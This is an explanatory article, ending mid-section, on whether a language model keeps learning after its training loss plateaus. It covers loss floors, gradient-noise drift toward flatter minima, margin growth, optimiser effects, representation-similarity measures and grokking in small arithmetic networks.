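# Does a language model stop learning when its loss converges?

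## What loss convergence means and what can still change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Training usually starts from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers, often billions of them) and repeats one step many times: give the model some text, compute the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted that text, and shift the weights slightly in a direction that would have lowered the loss. When the loss stops falling, people usually say that training has converged. Whether the model has also stopped learning depends on what "converged" means and on how much can change inside the network while its average prediction error stays the same.

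### From a missing word to a loss curve

Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the opening "I like my coffee with cream and", which a real text might continue with "sugar". If a model gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5, its penalty for that token is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If it gave "sugar" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties over all N tokens:

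$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Some models instead predict a masked token in the middle of a sentence. Their loss has the same form, but it uses the probability of the masked token rather than that of the next token.

Training loss is this average on the text the model learns from; validation loss is the same average on text held back from training. A network that sees a small dataset many times can memorise it, which leaves its validation loss far above its training loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that this gap is typically small in language modelling because the corpus is so large. Overfitting is therefore not the main worry when a language model's loss flattens.

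Researchers study past training runs using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers saved during training. Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, has public checkpoints from step 0, before any learning, to step 143,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of them, at doubling intervals up to step 512 and every 10,000 steps for most of the run. Samples this far apart could miss a change that appeared and disappeared within a few thousand steps late in training.

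Researchers can also examine the model's representations at each checkpoint. A representation is the vector of activations that the network computes for a token at a given layer. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives the probability of each token coming next.

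### Plateau, saturated accuracy, loss floor

By convergence, most people mean a plateau, a stretch of training in which the plotted loss hardly changes. This is a weak claim, because how flat a curve looks depends on the axes, and each point averages the loss over many tokens, which can hide gains on a few of them. The loss at the plateau also depends on the model's size and compute budget, not only on the language in its training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that developers can use size and budget to predict the final loss with reasonable accuracy.

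A model's accuracy has saturated when its top-ranked answer is right on every training example, or on as many as it can get right. The cross-entropy loss can keep falling after that. With two classes, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. Raising g from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from about 0.0067 to about 0.000045, nearly 150 times less, without changing the answer. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that small networks mostly lower their loss this way once they fit all their training examples. The gradient lines up with a direction that scales up the logits, usually by scaling up the weights, which reduces the loss but leaves the predictions the same.

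Grokking is when a network begins to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022. Because grokking happens after training accuracy has stopped improving, the loss can usually still fall.

After training accuracy saturates, the weights can change in direction as well as size. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the simplest case, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on data that a flat boundary can split without error. No finite weights minimise the loss, because scaling up weights that separate the data always lowers it further. After t steps the weight vector is ŵ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ defines the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the direction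 of the weights approaches that of ŵ only like 1/log t. Between step one thousand and step one million, the loss falls about a thousandfold while the remaining error in direction only halves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in this setting as growth of the norm with a slow rotation. This rotation moves the boundary, so it can change the answer on a new input. The theorem covers linear predictors and plain gradient descent; Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam lead to a different bias.

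Ordinary text is not separable in this sense, because the same opening can continue in different ways. Suppose "sugar" followed Trott's opening half the time and "honey" the other half. The best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5. It pays 0.69 every time and its top guess is right half the time, and no further training can help. The loss floor is this unavoidable penalty averaged over the whole data source, which equals the entropy of its true conditional probabilities. Any model's loss splits into two parts:

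$$L = \text{entropy of the source} + \text{KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's}$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, which is when the loss is at its minimum. A model can therefore reach its minimum loss with an accuracy far below 100%, and a classifier's loss can still be above its minimum when every prediction is correct.

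Calculating the loss floor requires knowing the process that produced the text. Liu and colleagues knew it because they generated the text themselves. The floor is 3.196 for text from their random grammar, 3.758 for text from their hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that emit tokens), and 1.865 for text they sampled from OPT, an existing language model. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so nobody can calculate how far a given plateau is above the floor. Liu and colleagues also described reaching the floor on real large-scale data as computationally challenging.

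### Equal loss, different internals

Two models with the same loss can make different predictions when that loss is above the floor, since one can be better on some tokens and worse on others. At the floor, the KL term is zero, so the models must make the same predictions on any text the source can produce, though their internals can still differ.

Liu and colleagues give a simple example in which sentences consist of equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model has to restore one that is masked. One solution sums the brackets and uses two neurons to find which kind is one short. Another takes a large set of random neurons and tunes their output weights until the model restores every masked bracket correctly, which amounts to memorising. Both reach zero loss (here a squared error), but the sum computed in the first solution also works on arbitrary strings of brackets, where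 the imbalance can be any number.

They also measured the difference on their grammar-generated text. They compared a transformer, the standard language model architecture, with an idealised lookup table that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities. The table's loss was 3.196, the lowest possible, and the 235-million-parameter transformer's was 3.204. Yet a linear classifier trained to recover a hidden grammatical symbol scored 89.9% on the transformer's representations and 71.2% on the table's. The lookup table didn't come from training, so it proves that a solution with perfect loss and poor representations exists, but not that an ordinary training run would end up near it.

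Two models can make almost identical predictions and still have very different internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about models that assign exactly the same probability to every output for every input. Their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided a diversity condition holds (roughly, the vectors must span the whole representation space). But Nielsen and colleagues also construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close while their representations are far from linearly related. They shuffle the output vectors, move the clusters of inputs to match, and then lengthen the output vectors until both models are almost certain of the same answers. Near-certainty suits labelled images better than text, and they found the effect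 in practice in image classifiers. Even for language models, though, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real models never agree exactly, and it covers only the last layer.

### Weights, function and reorganisation

Weights, the input-output function and representations all change during training, and these changes are easy to confuse. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, distinguish them in a network with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x, whose hidden representation is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the weights and the hidden representation but not the output. This leaves so much freedom that, on one task, they chose weights that made the hidden vectors of the items trace the outline of an elephant while the error stayed at its minimum. Changing only W₂ alters the function but not the hidden representation.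 Weights that respond only to inputs absent from the data can drift without changing the function or the hidden representation on that data.

So movement of the weights is poor evidence that a model is still learning, and so are some changes in its representations. If every vector in a layer rotates in the same way, the next layer can undo the rotation, and all distances and angles between examples stay the same. Renumbering the neurons is a special case of this. Multiplying every vector by the same constant also preserves angles and the ratios between distances. Here, reorganisation means a change in the representations, or in the computation producing them, that goes beyond rotation and rescaling.

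Researchers disagree about where to draw that line. The next layer can undo any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, and Nielsen and colleagues treat representations related by such a map as equivalent. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, would count the stretching as a real difference. They argue that gradient descent learns faster along directions of large variance, and that networks trained from different starting points share those directions. They also prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, a similarity measure invariant to all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, which makes it useless.

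The elephant example raises the question of why trained representations would ever be orderly, which Braun and colleagues partly answer. A network must use representations tied to the task's structure if it has to withstand small random changes to its weights, but not if it only has to withstand noisy inputs.

### Probes, similarity indices and effective rank

The most common instrument is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a frozen model's representations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure the model without affecting it. Probes measure how accessible a property is. A processed representation holds no more information than the raw input, but the information can be in a form that a simple classifier can use.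 If probe accuracy rises between two checkpoints with equal loss, the property has become easier to read out.

A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses this gap between correlation and use, and the need for baselines. Probes can do well even on untrained networks. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, passing the images through random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. One control that Belinkov describes is to retrain the probe on randomised labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels.

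A similarity index compares two sets of representations without choosing a property first. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), the index that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, one runs the same examples through two checkpoints, centres the activations, and computes the dot product of every pair of examples within each checkpoint. CKA is the cosine between the two resulting tables. With activation matrices X and Y, its linear version is

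$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotation and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged. Unequal stretching does not. Take two uncorrelated features of equal variance and triple one of them: CKA between the old and new versions is about 0.78, though the next layer could undo the change with a single multiplication. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds duplicated and redundant features to the things that shift the raw score, so a drop in CKA late in training is a reason to look further and does not establish a new computation by itself.

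Effective rank is the number of directions that a set of representations effectively uses. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compute it from the final layer's vector at the last token of many passages. They find the principal directions of variation, write pᵢ for the share of the total variance along direction i, and take

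$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Two directions with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.38, since the second direction contributes little. Rotation and uniform rescaling also leave this number unchanged, but so does swapping what two directions encode, which is clearly a reorganisation. Variance is also a poor guide to importance. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 0.225.

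### The case for yes and the case for no

The case that a language model stops learning when its loss converges starts from the fact that training optimises the loss. When the loss reaches its lowest possible value, the model already gives the best possible prediction in every context. Any later changes are between solutions that are equally good at the task, and much of that change may be rotation, rescaling or aimless drift. Above that minimum, lower loss generally goes with better performance on other tasks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so developers use it to guide training. On this view, an ability that seems to appear after convergence does so because the loss was still falling, by too little to see on the plot or on too few tokens to move the average.

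A language model may keep learning after its loss converges, because models with different internals can produce the same outputs, and training keeps changing the internals. Even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty, so each new batch still produces a gradient at the lowest possible loss, and the weights keep changing. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on downstream tasks kept rising after the pre-training loss had levelled off close to its known minimum. In models of real text, Li and colleagues found that effective rank fell, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again, while the loss fell almost steadily.

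The loss that Li and colleagues tracked was still falling, so their findings are compatible with the view that learning ends when loss converges. The result of Liu and colleagues challenges that view more directly, but it comes from simplified text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. A decisive counterexample would be a model of ordinary human text that reorganises internally, and gains some ability as a result, while its loss stays constant.

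## Theory of why weights keep moving when the loss is flat

A language model's weights keep changing at the loss floor because each batch of text still produces a gradient. Liu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the noise in these gradients moves the weights in a consistent direction, towards flatter parts of the loss surface. Their proof uses "converged" in its strictest sense, to mean that the model is exactly at the floor.

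### Gradient noise at the loss floor

Suppose again that "sugar" and "honey" each follow "I like my coffee with cream and" half the time. A perfect model gives them equal probabilities, so the gap g between their logits is zero. If the next training text has "sugar", the slope of the loss with respect to g is −0.5, and the update raises g. If it has "honey", the slope is +0.5, and the update lowers g. The slopes average to zero, but their variance is 0.25. So stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic algorithm that updates the weights after each small random batch, never stops changing them. By contrast, when a classifier fits labels with no randomness, its gradient on every example shrinks towards zero along with the loss.

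The second derivative of the loss at g = 0, its curvature, is also 0.25, and this is not a coincidence. With many weights θ, the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian ∇²L(θ), and the noise in the gradient has a covariance matrix Σ(θ). Lemma 4.2 of Liu and colleagues states that at the loss floor, with one example per batch, the two are equal:

$$\Sigma(\theta) = \nabla^2 L(\theta)$$

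The proof is short. A model's probabilities add up to 1 whatever its weights are, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. Written as averages over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities p, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \ln p] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla \ln p\,(\nabla \ln p)^{T}] = 0$$

When the loss is at its floor, the model's probabilities are the true ones, so both terms are also averages over real text. The first term is then minus the Hessian of the loss. The second is the covariance of the gradient, because the gradient's mean is zero at a minimum. Above the floor, the model's probabilities differ from those of the text, so the argument no longer holds.

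### From noise to drift

Most of the theory of how this noise moves the weights in a consistent direction comes from Li, Wang and Arora's *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). They assume that the minimisers form a smooth, connected set Γ, like the bottom of a winding valley. Moving along the bottom leaves the loss unchanged, and moving up the walls raises it. Gradient noise keeps pushing the weights slightly up the walls, and the gradient pulls them back.

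Gradient noise and the pull toward the minimum balance after roughly 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate that multiplies each gradient. In a direction with curvature h, each step adds noise of variance η²h, while the pull removes about 2ηhv from the existing variance v. The two are equal when v = η/2. The curvature cancels because the noise variance is proportional to it, so the weights jitter by the same amount in every curved direction.

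The jitter raises the average loss by half the variance times the curvature, summed over directions, or (η/4) Tr[∇²L]. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries and also the sum of the curvatures, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. Since the same jitter costs more where the walls are steep, the average gradient along the valley bottom isn't quite zero. It moves the weights towards wider stretches of the valley by about (η²/4) ∇Tr[∇²L] per step. If k steps count as time t = η²k, the result is Theorem 4.3 of Liu and colleagues:

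$$d\theta = -\tfrac{1}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}[\nabla^2 L(\theta)]\,dt$$

where ∇_Γ is the gradient along the set of minimisers. Substantial movement takes on the order of 1/η² steps, which is 10,000 for a learning rate of 0.01 and a million for 0.001. With B examples in a batch, the coefficient becomes 1/(4B).

Blanc and colleagues described this drift in 2020, but their analysis covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, too few for the weights to get far. Li, Wang and Arora followed it for η^(−2) steps and allowed noise of any shape. For example, if the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights wander randomly along the valley while drifting towards a lower sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures. The earlier work added fresh random errors to the training labels at every step to get noise that matches the Hessian. Text is already unpredictable, so Liu and colleagues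 could drop the artificial errors.

This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to pick some solutions over others with the same loss.

### A worked example with two weights

In a simple example, a model predicts one number as the product of its two weights, a and b. The target is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best prediction is 1, which gives a loss of 0.5. Every pair of weights with ab = 1 gives this minimum loss, and the trace of the Hessian there is a² + b². The pair (4, 0.25) has a trace of 16.06, while (1, 1) has a trace of 2, the smallest possible.

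Let r = ab − y be the error on a target y. One step of SGD changes a by −ηrb and b by −ηra. Squaring and subtracting the new weights, the cross terms cancel, leaving

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\eta^2 r^2)(a^2-b^2)$$

When ab = 1, the error is +1 or −1 at every step, so r² = 1. The difference between a² and b² therefore shrinks by a fraction η² per step, whichever target comes up. Under the drift equation with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move from (4, 0.25) to about (2.5, 0.4) after 10,000 steps, where the trace is about 6.2, and are within 3% of (1, 1) after 50,000 steps. If the target were always exactly 1, the error would be zero and the weights would stay at (4, 0.25).

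The prediction stays centred on 1 during the drift, but the loss still falls slightly. Jitter keeps the loss above its floor by (η/4)(a² + b²), which is 0.04 at the start and 0.005 at the end. With a learning rate of 0.001, this excess falls only from 0.004 to 0.0005, which would be easy to miss on a noisy curve. The loss is exactly flat during the drift only in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero.

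### Margin growth on separable data

Weights can also keep moving late in training without gradient noise, because they slowly turn towards the direction with the widest margin. Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers on separable data. The turn happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially with its margin. An example with a margin of 5 pulls about 150 times harder than one with a margin of 10. Doubling the weights doubles both margins and raises that ratio to about 22,000, so the examples nearest the boundary increasingly determine where the boundary goes.

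Similar results hold for some deep networks trained by gradient descent, but the results for Adam are more mixed. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analysed a continuous-time version of Adam on two-class problems, with gradients computed over the whole dataset. If the learning rate decays fast enough, Adam favours a wide margin relative to the size of the largest weight. They also proved that Adam does not maximise any fixed margin of the usual kind in linear networks with more than two layers trained at a constant learning rate. The final direction of the weights then depends on the path that training took, including the starting weights.

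They also found that the loss in this constant-rate case eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by β₂, which controls how long past squared gradients affect Adam's updates. For the common value of 0.999, the loss would halve about every 1,400 steps.

Recordings from mice provide a rough test of whether late margin growth happens outside these equations. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) reanalysed activity in the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells, in four mice. The mice had learned to distinguish one target odour from hundreds of others almost perfectly, and then trained on the same task for another 18 days. The researchers refitted a classifier to the neural activity over those days and found that its margin between the odours grew. The average correlation between responses to target and non-target odours fell from −0.04 to −0.49 in one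 mouse and became more negative in two others, but rose from −0.18 to −0.11 in the fourth. In a small neural network trained on a simulated version of the task, the margin also grew after training accuracy became perfect.

The mouse experiment supports the idea that representations can keep changing after accuracy saturates. It can't test the theory that gradient noise keeps weights moving at a loss floor, because it measured the mice's choices, which have no known cross-entropy loss, and nobody knows what learning algorithm the cortex uses. Ordinary text is also not separable, so margin growth could apply at most to the parts of text that the context fully determines.

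### Weight decay

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the two-weight example, a decay strength of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01 shrink the difference between a² and b² by about 0.02% per step, twice as fast as the noise does. Weight decay would therefore move (4, 0.25) towards equal weights even if the target had no noise. It also makes the prediction settle at 0.99 instead of 1.

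When many solutions have nearly the same loss, weight decay keeps moving the model towards those with smaller weights after the prediction error has stopped improving. This is one candidate explanation for grokking on modular addition. What counts as "smaller" depends on the optimiser. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that AdamW, the variant of Adam that Liu and colleagues used, shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient update. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li that if AdamW's weights converge, they meet the conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight. Those conditions don't involve the sum of squared weights, which ordinary weight decay penalises.

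### Diffusion after performance has converged

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) measured late weight movement directly in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*. They took convolutional image classifiers of five architectures, which others had already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. Performance had plateaued, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed. Their squared distance from the starting weights grew as k^c, where k is the number of steps and c is a constant.

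In ordinary diffusion, such as a pollen grain drifting in water, the exponent c is 1. Kunin and colleagues found exponents that differed from 1 and varied with the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (the fraction of each update that carries over into the next). They call this anomalous diffusion. A higher learning rate lowered the exponent, which they attribute to oscillations in which the weights overshoot and swing back, cancelling part of their movement.

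The drift theory requires the weights to jitter equally widely in steep and shallow directions. Kunin and colleagues tracked the weights of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, along two directions whose curvatures differed about sixfold, and found that the weights spread about equally far in both. They had predicted this by assuming that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Lemma 4.2 implies the same proportionality for a language model at its loss floor.

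But their explanation treats the loss as a bowl with the same Hessian everywhere, so it has no flatter region for the weights to drift towards. They also tracked weights rather than representations, so the weights could have moved a long way without the networks computing anything new.

### Where real pretraining departs from the theorem

Theorem 4.3 applies to plain SGD with a vanishing learning rate, starting from an exact minimiser in a smooth, connected set. The loss of a model of human text can plateau above its floor while the ordinary gradient is still nonzero. If a model did settle in a local minimum above the floor, the more general framework of Li, Wang and Arora could still apply, but the drift might lower something other than the trace.

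The assumption that minimisers are connected is easier to accept. Large networks have many more weights than they need, and experiments have repeatedly found simple low-loss paths between separate solutions. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, also cite evidence that language model training follows something like a river valley, with many low-loss solutions along the bottom. This evidence makes the assumption plausible but does not establish that the solutions are exact minimisers.

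The learning rate is a bigger problem. The theorem applies in the limit where the learning rate η goes to zero and the number of steps grows like 1/η², but a real run has a fixed number of steps, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Cutting it to a tenth slows the drift per step a hundredfold. Large batches also slow the drift. Liu and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and trained each model for more than 30,000 steps. With batches that size, the first part of the two-weight example, which took 10,000 steps, would take about 41 million. The comparison is rough, because a large network has a different loss surface and their optimiser was AdamW, but it is a reason to doubt that the theorem alone explains the flattening they observed.

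Does Adam drift towards flatness at all? Li, Wen and Lyu extended the slow-drift analysis to it and found that, when the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian H, Adam's resting points satisfy the first-order condition for minimising

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big[\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2}\big]$$

which is the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. By Lemma 4.2, a language model at the floor meets the condition on the noise. In the two-weight example this measure is |a| + |b|, so Adam also ends at (1, 1), but the two optimisers can end up in different places when there are more weights.

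The proof leaves out weight decay and requires β₂ to approach 1 so quickly that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to η². Recent large language models often use a β₂ of 0.95, which means Adam averages squared gradients over about the last 20 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, 1 − β₂ is then 0.05, or 50,000 times η².

An earlier paper, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), found the opposite, that Adam typically favours sharper regions. Li, Wen and Lyu attribute the difference to the earlier work's use of updates computed from the whole dataset and its shorter stretch of training. Their own analysis includes gradient noise and covers about 1/η² steps.

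In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) then added batch noise to the earlier approach and found that raising β₂ strengthens the push towards sharpness when batches are large but can counteract it when they are small. Their experiments, with small language models and one larger single-pass pretraining run, matched this prediction. So for Adam, the optimiser that developers use, even the direction of the drift depends on settings that the SGD theorem doesn't include.

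### Flatter minima and useful features

The two-weight example also shows that a minimum can become flatter without the model learning anything. If a is the first layer of a tiny network and b is the second, then for an input of 1, the hidden activation falls from 4 to 1 during the drift, and the second layer compensates. The trace drops eightfold, but the drift has only rescaled the representation. Critics of flatness make the same point about large networks, where rescaling the weights can change standard measures of flatness without altering any output. Cattaneo and Shigida note that researchers have proposed measures without this defect, but that the evidence for them is mixed.

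Drift can lead a model to the right answer when the training data alone don't determine it. Li, Wang and Arora studied a linear model with d coefficients, only κ of which should be nonzero, and wrote each coefficient as u² − v². In this model, moving to flatter parts of the loss means shrinking the sum of u² + v², which pushes unneeded coefficients to zero. They proved that SGD with noisy labels finds the right coefficients from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. With 50 nonzero coefficients out of 10,000, κ ln d is about 460.

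Which kind of flatness helps depends on the problem. On a sparse regression of that size, Li, Wen and Lyu found that Adam recovered the coefficients from about 420 examples, while SGD improved more gradually as they added data. When the task was to recover a low-rank matrix, Adam reached a lower value of its own sharpness measure than SGD did but made larger errors on new data, although their training errors were similar.

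In these examples, the training loss had reached its minimum but the loss on new data had not, so there was still something to learn about the task. A language model at its loss floor cannot improve further on its own data source. Any benefit from further drift must therefore appear on other tasks, through changes in the representations, but Theorem 4.3 describes only the weights. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution has useful features for a one-layer transformer trained on sentences made of brackets. For larger models, they found a correlation between a falling trace and rising accuracy on other tasks.

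## Grokking in small networks trained on arithmetic

Small networks trained on arithmetic are the best-known example of learning that happens after the training loss has converged. Researchers know the right answer to every problem the network hasn't seen, and they can analyze the trained network to find out how it computes its answers. This lets them compare changes inside the network with the loss at the same point in training.

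### Division modulo 97

Researchers at OpenAI first reported grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of operations, such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, so the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the problems.

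The division table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting its embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols). It got almost every training problem right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. With batches of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training problems.

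Training accuracy converged early, when the network still had almost everything to learn about the unseen half of the table. Each division problem has one certain answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero. The loss on the unseen half was far above that, and it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained a network on part of a table of ways to rearrange five objects. When they used 25–30% of the table for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger shares, training and validation accuracy rose together. On one polynomial, the network did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

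### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using AdamW with strong weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. Every step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the data).

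The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so counting up from 0 to 113 makes k full turns and ends where it started. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of this angle for each of the two inputs, a and b. Call these two angles α and β. The attention and neuron layers then combine their sines and cosines using school trigonometry:

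$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, for every candidate answer c, which has the angle γ = w_k·c, the output weights compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency would separate the candidate answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 and 112/113 of a turn is almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the right one.

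Nanda and colleagues first took a Fourier transform of the embeddings, which splits the way they vary from 0 to 112 into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were strong, and the later layers used five of them. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits. Along those directions, the neurons' activity matched the sine or cosine of w_k(a + b), which explained 93–98% of the variance.

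They also tested the algorithm by removing parts of it. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing only the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

These deletions are stronger evidence than the Fourier spectrum. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) on the same ordinary text. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger signal at a period of 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe predicted a number's last digit from them no better than chance. Counts of how often each number appears in the text have a similar spectrum.

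### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the logits that belong to the circular algorithm at the five key frequencies, and measured how well the network did. For the excluded loss, they deleted the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training problems. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five would hardly affect it, but a network that relies on the circular algorithm should do badly without them.

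For about the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training data. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, which means the network was fitting the training problems without using the key frequencies. Test loss and restricted loss stayed high.

The circular algorithm formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Training loss and test loss were both flat on the plot during this period, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network still answered the training problems correctly, but it increasingly relied on a different computation to do so.

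Test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, a phase that Nanda and colleagues call cleanup. The restricted loss kept falling, the embeddings became more concentrated on a few frequencies, and the sum of the squared weights fell sharply. The network had already learned the algorithm and was now losing what it had memorised, which had been interfering with its answers to unseen problems.

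This is a clear case of a network reorganising during a plateau in training loss. The reorganisation took about 8,000 steps, was gradual, and began long before test accuracy jumped. AdamW was still shrinking the weights, and the sum of their squares fell smoothly while the algorithm formed, so plotting the weight penalty alongside the training loss would have shown that training was not over. Test cross-entropy was also still high, and later fell to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

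Researchers can calculate both measures only in hindsight, because they need to know which frequencies the network ends up using. Nanda and colleagues note that they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Competition between two circuits

Nanda and colleagues explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that each carry out a computation. The memorising circuit forms first because it quickly reduces the training loss. The circular circuit gives the same answers on the training data with smaller weights, so relying on it instead leaves the cross-entropy about the same but reduces the weight penalty. Prieto and colleagues credit Varma and colleagues (2023) with a similar argument about the efficiency of solutions that generalise.

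This explanation fits the shorter delays that Power and colleagues found with larger training sets. A memorising circuit has to store every training problem, so it should need more weight as the training set grows, while the circular circuit needs no more. A larger training set should therefore favour the circular circuit sooner. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training.

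*Omnigrok* (2022) describes a similar process in terms of the overall size of the weights, and attributes grokking to a mismatch between training loss and test loss. Above a certain weight size, many solutions fit the training data but fail on new data, so a network that starts there fits its training data quickly but generalises slowly. The paper also demonstrates grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, although the effect was weaker and the training set-up slightly non-standard.

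But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other regularisation, yet Power and colleagues saw it in a million-step division run that used none. The experiments differ in several ways, including the share of the table used for training, which was 30% for Nanda and colleagues and 50% for Power and colleagues. If circuits do compete, something other than weight decay must sometimes favour the one that generalises. It may be the slow growth of margins on separable data.

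### Grokking in a linear model

A late jump in test accuracy can also happen in a model with no circuits. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied a linear model trained on random examples to copy another linear model. The trained model has no hidden layer, so it has no internal representation to reorganise.

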